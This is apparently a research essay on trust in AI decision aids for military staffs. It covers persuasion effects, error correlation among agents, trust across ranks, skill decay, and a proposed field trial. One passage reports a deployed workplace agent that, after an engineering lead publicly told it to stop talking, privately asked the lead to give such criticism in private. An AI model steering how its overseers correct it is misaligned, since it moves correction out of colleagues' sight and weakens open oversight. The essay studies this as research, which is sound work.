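A language model can recommend an action, but it can also change what a person believes about a problem, and so affect decisions they later make without it. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 38% to 44% of participants changed a decision from approval to rejection after a conversation with an AI. The share was similar across versions of the AI that differed in warmth and in how much they tailored their answers. Of the kinds of trust analyzed, only trust in the AI's competence had a significant effect on the final decision.

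Researchers usually count how often AI advice leads people to switch to a better or worse answer. Those counts don't suit open-ended writing, such as a commander's intent, but researchers could measure the advice's lasting influence instead. For example, an assistant might give officers advice for a week that puts speed ahead of concealment. If the advice has changed how they think, they should favour faster routes on a later test without the assistant, even if they rejected most of its recommendations. If only officers who accepted most of the recommendations do so, ordinary reliance may be enough to explain the result.

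An agent can influence people without arguing for anything, in ways that a count of accepted recommendations would not capture. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that a large technology company deployed in more than 20 teams over five months. Each team had its own copy, which could read the team's chats and documents and act without a request. The researchers interviewed 17 users. One noticed that when the agent proposed a meeting, colleagues had to turn down a meeting that neither of them had wanted. In another team, an engineering lead publicly told the agent to stop talking. The agent sent the lead a private message asking for such criticism in private, which impressed the lead.

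### Many agents and many users

In some of the experiments that Hughes and Habli reviewed, several people shared one AI, and in others one person worked with several AIs. None had several people working with several AIs, although a headquarters often will.

Errors can add up across agents. If ten agents each do one step correctly 99% of the time, and any error spoils the result, the result will be right only about 90% of the time. Agents can check one another, but this helps much less if they make the same mistakes. If three agents vote and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are unrelated, but 10% of the time when the agents are identical copies.

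A theory of trust in multiple agents needs to include how independent of one another a soldier thinks the agents are. It should predict that telling her the agents all run on one model lowers her confidence in a unanimous answer, but not in a single agent's answer. If she trusts agreement among three copies of one model as much as agreement among three different models, she is considering how many agents agree but not whether they are independent.

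Agents may also revise a plan while carrying it out, which Lou and colleagues call trajectory uncertainty. The soldier then has no finished recommendation to judge and has to decide when to interrupt. One prediction is that people who approve each small change will accept a plan they would have rejected if they had compared its first and last versions.

When a whole staff uses the same software, trust between people matters too. Shi and colleagues note that "trust" can mean one person's reliance on an AI, confidence among colleagues or confidence in the institution that runs the system. Only 20 of the 86 papers they reviewed specified who could see the AI's output. In a headquarters, an analyst who sees an AI score of 60% may report a "possible launcher". Her section chief may then brief it as "a launcher", so the commander never learns there was a score.

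If trust works this way, the commander should be more confident in the report than the analyst who wrote it. After a mistake, a commander who did not know that software was involved should lose trust in the analyst, while one who had seen the score should lose more trust in the software. If confidence is the same at every rank, a theory of the individual user may be enough. Trust may also affect relations among the staff. *Addressing the Spread of Trust and Distrust in Distributed Human-AI Teaming Constellations* describes research on how AI changes trust between human teammates.

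A shared agent also has no obvious superior. One interviewee in Qadri and colleagues' study compared their agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people. Some users moved sensitive hiring discussions to places the agent could not see. Staff officers who did this would protect their secrets, but their colleagues would then rely on advice from the agent that did not account for those facts.

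### Skill and trust over a career

Most theories treat a soldier's skill as fixed while her trust in the software changes. Over several years, skill and trust probably affect each other. A skilled analyst notices the software's errors, so she keeps checking it and stays in practice. A less skilled analyst notices few errors, so she trusts the software more, checks it less and gets less practice. Two lieutenants who start with slightly different abilities could differ widely in skill by the time they are captains, even after using the same software with the same error rate.

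This predicts that trust will rise most among the soldiers whose unaided skill falls most. A one-hour experiment can't test that, and *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions takes place in single sessions. It also cites some longer studies, in which chess players improved or stagnated depending on how they used AI feedback, and logistics professionals came to trust a system over time although they recognised its imperfections. These studies make the prediction plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to measure skill and trust in the same people for months.

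The Army has a practical interest in the answer. Air University lists research questions from the Army's personnel headquarters and the Joint Special Operations University, including how to redesign leader development for soldiers who will work with AI throughout their careers.

### Three routes to a better theory

Researchers could extend theories of human teams. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies expert committee's report on AI in military operations, argues for this. The committee accepts Ben Shneiderman's point that the word "teammate" can mislead people about what a machine can do, but holds that people and AI can still form a team, even with unequal authority, if they depend on one another to complete a task. Team theory helps explain how members cover for one another and who needs to know what when plans change. Lou and colleagues also build on team theory, but warn that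 repeated interaction with an adaptive agent could widen a misunderstanding instead of correcting it.

Some of the concepts fit software badly. Hughes and Habli had to redefine physical distance and team lifespan before applying them to it. The evidence against this route would be stronger if measures of shared mental models added nothing once researchers knew how well each soldier could predict the machine's errors.

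Another approach is to extend the theory of automation. John Lee, whose work with Katrina See gave the standard definition of trust in automation, later developed a model with Erin Chiou in which trust evolves through repeated interactions and depends on how each side's choices affect the other. According to the National Academies report, this approach helps explain two results that seem odd if only calibration matters. Calibrating trust helps little when the person and the machine tend to fail on the same cases. Relying on a machine that performs worse than oneself can also be sensible if it frees attention for something more important.

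A hypothetical analyst illustrates the second result. She is right 90% of the time and her software is right 80% of the time, but she has time for only 40 of 100 pictures. Leaving the other 60 to the software should not count as over-reliance, because together they will get 84 right on average, 36 by her and 48 by the software.

Chiou and Lee's model covers two parties and, as the committee notes, does not address trust in groups of three or more. This approach would be in doubt if units relied on their software to very different degrees depending on who else could see its output, even when the software was equally reliable and the units had equal workloads and equal individual trust.

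The remaining approach treats people and machines as one system. The committee observed in its report that a team's performance is not the sum of its members' performances. Quandt builds on this observation in *Human-AI Teaming*, a review of the report, and argues for a mathematical model of the whole human-machine team, based on trade-offs between its structure and its performance. Qadri and colleagues' interviews led them to a related view, that agents are new actors in an organisation and change the work of everyone around them.

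This approach suits a case like the strike on the school in Minab, where the reported failures ranged from unconnected databases to staff cuts. Measuring one officer's trust would not capture all of these. But a theory in which everything affects everything else can explain any accident afterwards, so it needs to predict something beforehand. The theory would be unnecessary if testing the people and the software separately, and measuring how much their errors overlap, accurately predicted how well they perform together. It also needs a separate account of responsibility, because only people can be court-martialled.

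Automation theory looks like the best place to start, because it already makes numerical predictions that could turn out wrong. Researchers can borrow from the other two where it fails.

### The research agendas of 2022 and 2026

In 2022, the committee set six research objectives on trust. It wanted researchers to study how situations and goals affect trust, what happens when people and AI can direct each other, and whether cooperation is a better measure of trust than reliance. It also asked for separate studies of distrust, models of how trust changes over time, and research on trust across several levels of command.

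Progress since then has been uneven. Scharowski and colleagues have tested trust and distrust as separate scores, and several experiments have tracked trust from trial to trial. But the field still has no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions, according to recent reviews cited by Biswas and colleagues. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes the research as fragmented and often based on older topics such as trust calibration, with too little on how teams adapt. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) calls for new approaches to delegation and shared responsibility. The committee gave its near-term objectives up to five years, which would be until 2027. If most experiments still pair one person with one AI, research on several levels of command has barely begun.

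In its *Funding Opportunity Announcement for Basic Scientific Research* (2025), the call for fiscal year 2026, the Army Research Institute asked for new ways to measure shared mental models, collective efficacy and trust, both for the team and for each member's contribution. It also asked how ad hoc teams develop, how team members can sustain or repair trust as people come and go, and how much trust in the organisation matters compared with trust in team members. The last question is close to the problem of trust in a chain of command.

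The section on teams mentions machines as members only once, in a sentence about functions that may pass to "non-human team members". It is unclear whether the question about trust repair includes them. A researcher could therefore answer most of the call by studying only people, which would leave open whether the results apply to a squad with a robot.

The call also says that using military participants is "neither necessary nor encouraged", and that the institute is unlikely to arrange access to soldiers or to existing Army data. This is reasonable, because basic research aims at general principles and soldiers' time is scarce. But some findings will transfer to soldiers better than others. Students probably learn from a machine's successes and failures in much the same way as soldiers. Studies of students can't show how a captain treats a report from a sergeant she has known for two years,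 or whether a private will question software that a colonel has endorsed. Even the rate at which people follow wrong advice may not transfer, since the West Point cadets did so less than half as often as civilians of a similar age.

The National Academies' *Human Sciences*, a review of the Army Research Laboratory's work in 2019, found that many of the laboratory's studies used college students, and recommended using more soldiers or students in officer training. It also suggested doing fundamental research on civilians first and then repeating the tests with military personnel. That order makes sense if someone funds the repeat tests. The 2026 call would not fund them, because it excludes projects that are mainly human-factors studies or evaluations of training programmes. The Army Research Institute's *Broad Agency Announcement for Basic, Applied, and Advanced Scientific Research*, which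 stays open until April 2028, might fund them. West Point could not lead a project under that announcement, but the institute could pay West Point to take part.

### A study that could separate the theories

The second step could be a six-month trial in which 60 six-soldier intelligence sections label vehicles in recorded drone video. The researchers would already know what is in the video, so nobody's life would depend on the answers. They would randomly assign 12 sections to work without AI and 48 to use software that proposes labels.

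The software changes after three months. The old version sometimes mistakes tractors for missile launchers. The new one has the same overall accuracy but mistakes lorries fitted with cranes for launchers instead. A soldier who has only one overall level of trust in the software has no reason to change that level, and will keep checking for mislabelled tractors. The researchers ensure that 40 of the next 2,000 labels proposed to each section contain the new error, and count how many of these errors the section catches and how many correct labels it rejects.

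They also randomise two things among the 48 sections. In half of them, only the analysts learn what the update changed, and in the other half everyone does. Separately, in half the sections the officer who approves each label can open the video, and in the other half she sees only the analyst's report. The three routes then make different predictions:

| Route | Effect of telling the whole section | What best predicts the errors caught |
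|---|---|---|
| Extended automation theory | Little, because the analysts already know | Each analyst's skill, workload and trust in the new version |
| Extended human-team theory | A gain under both procedures, because the officer knows what to ask | How well members know who is checking what |
| One system | A gain under one procedure but not the other | The combination of notice and procedure, even among sections whose members score alike |

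If sections typically differ by about 15 percentage points in the share of errors they catch, comparing two groups of 24 sections would have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point gap. The one-system prediction is harder to test because it concerns a difference between two gains, which would have to be about 24 points to be detected as reliably. Without more sections, a null result on that prediction would be only weak evidence against it.

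All 60 sections take tests on new video without AI at the start, just before the update and at the end. The sections that never had the software show how much skill changes without it. Within each section that has it, two randomly chosen analysts also label some video unaided every week, while the others spend the same time working with the software. If skill affects trust, the analysts who practise should notice more errors and end up with better-calibrated trust, although nobody has told them anything extra about the software. If trust depends only on the machine's record, practice should not change it.

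Researchers can use the trial to test trust along the chain of command with little extra work, by asking the analyst and the approving officer separately how sure they are of the same label. Soldiers will also change posts during the six months, so researchers could record whether newcomers adopt their colleagues' level of trust in the software before they have seen it fail.

If individual scores predict which sections catch the new errors, the Army can keep certifying operators by testing them one at a time. Otherwise, it will have to retest whole sections together after a major update, which would cost far more.
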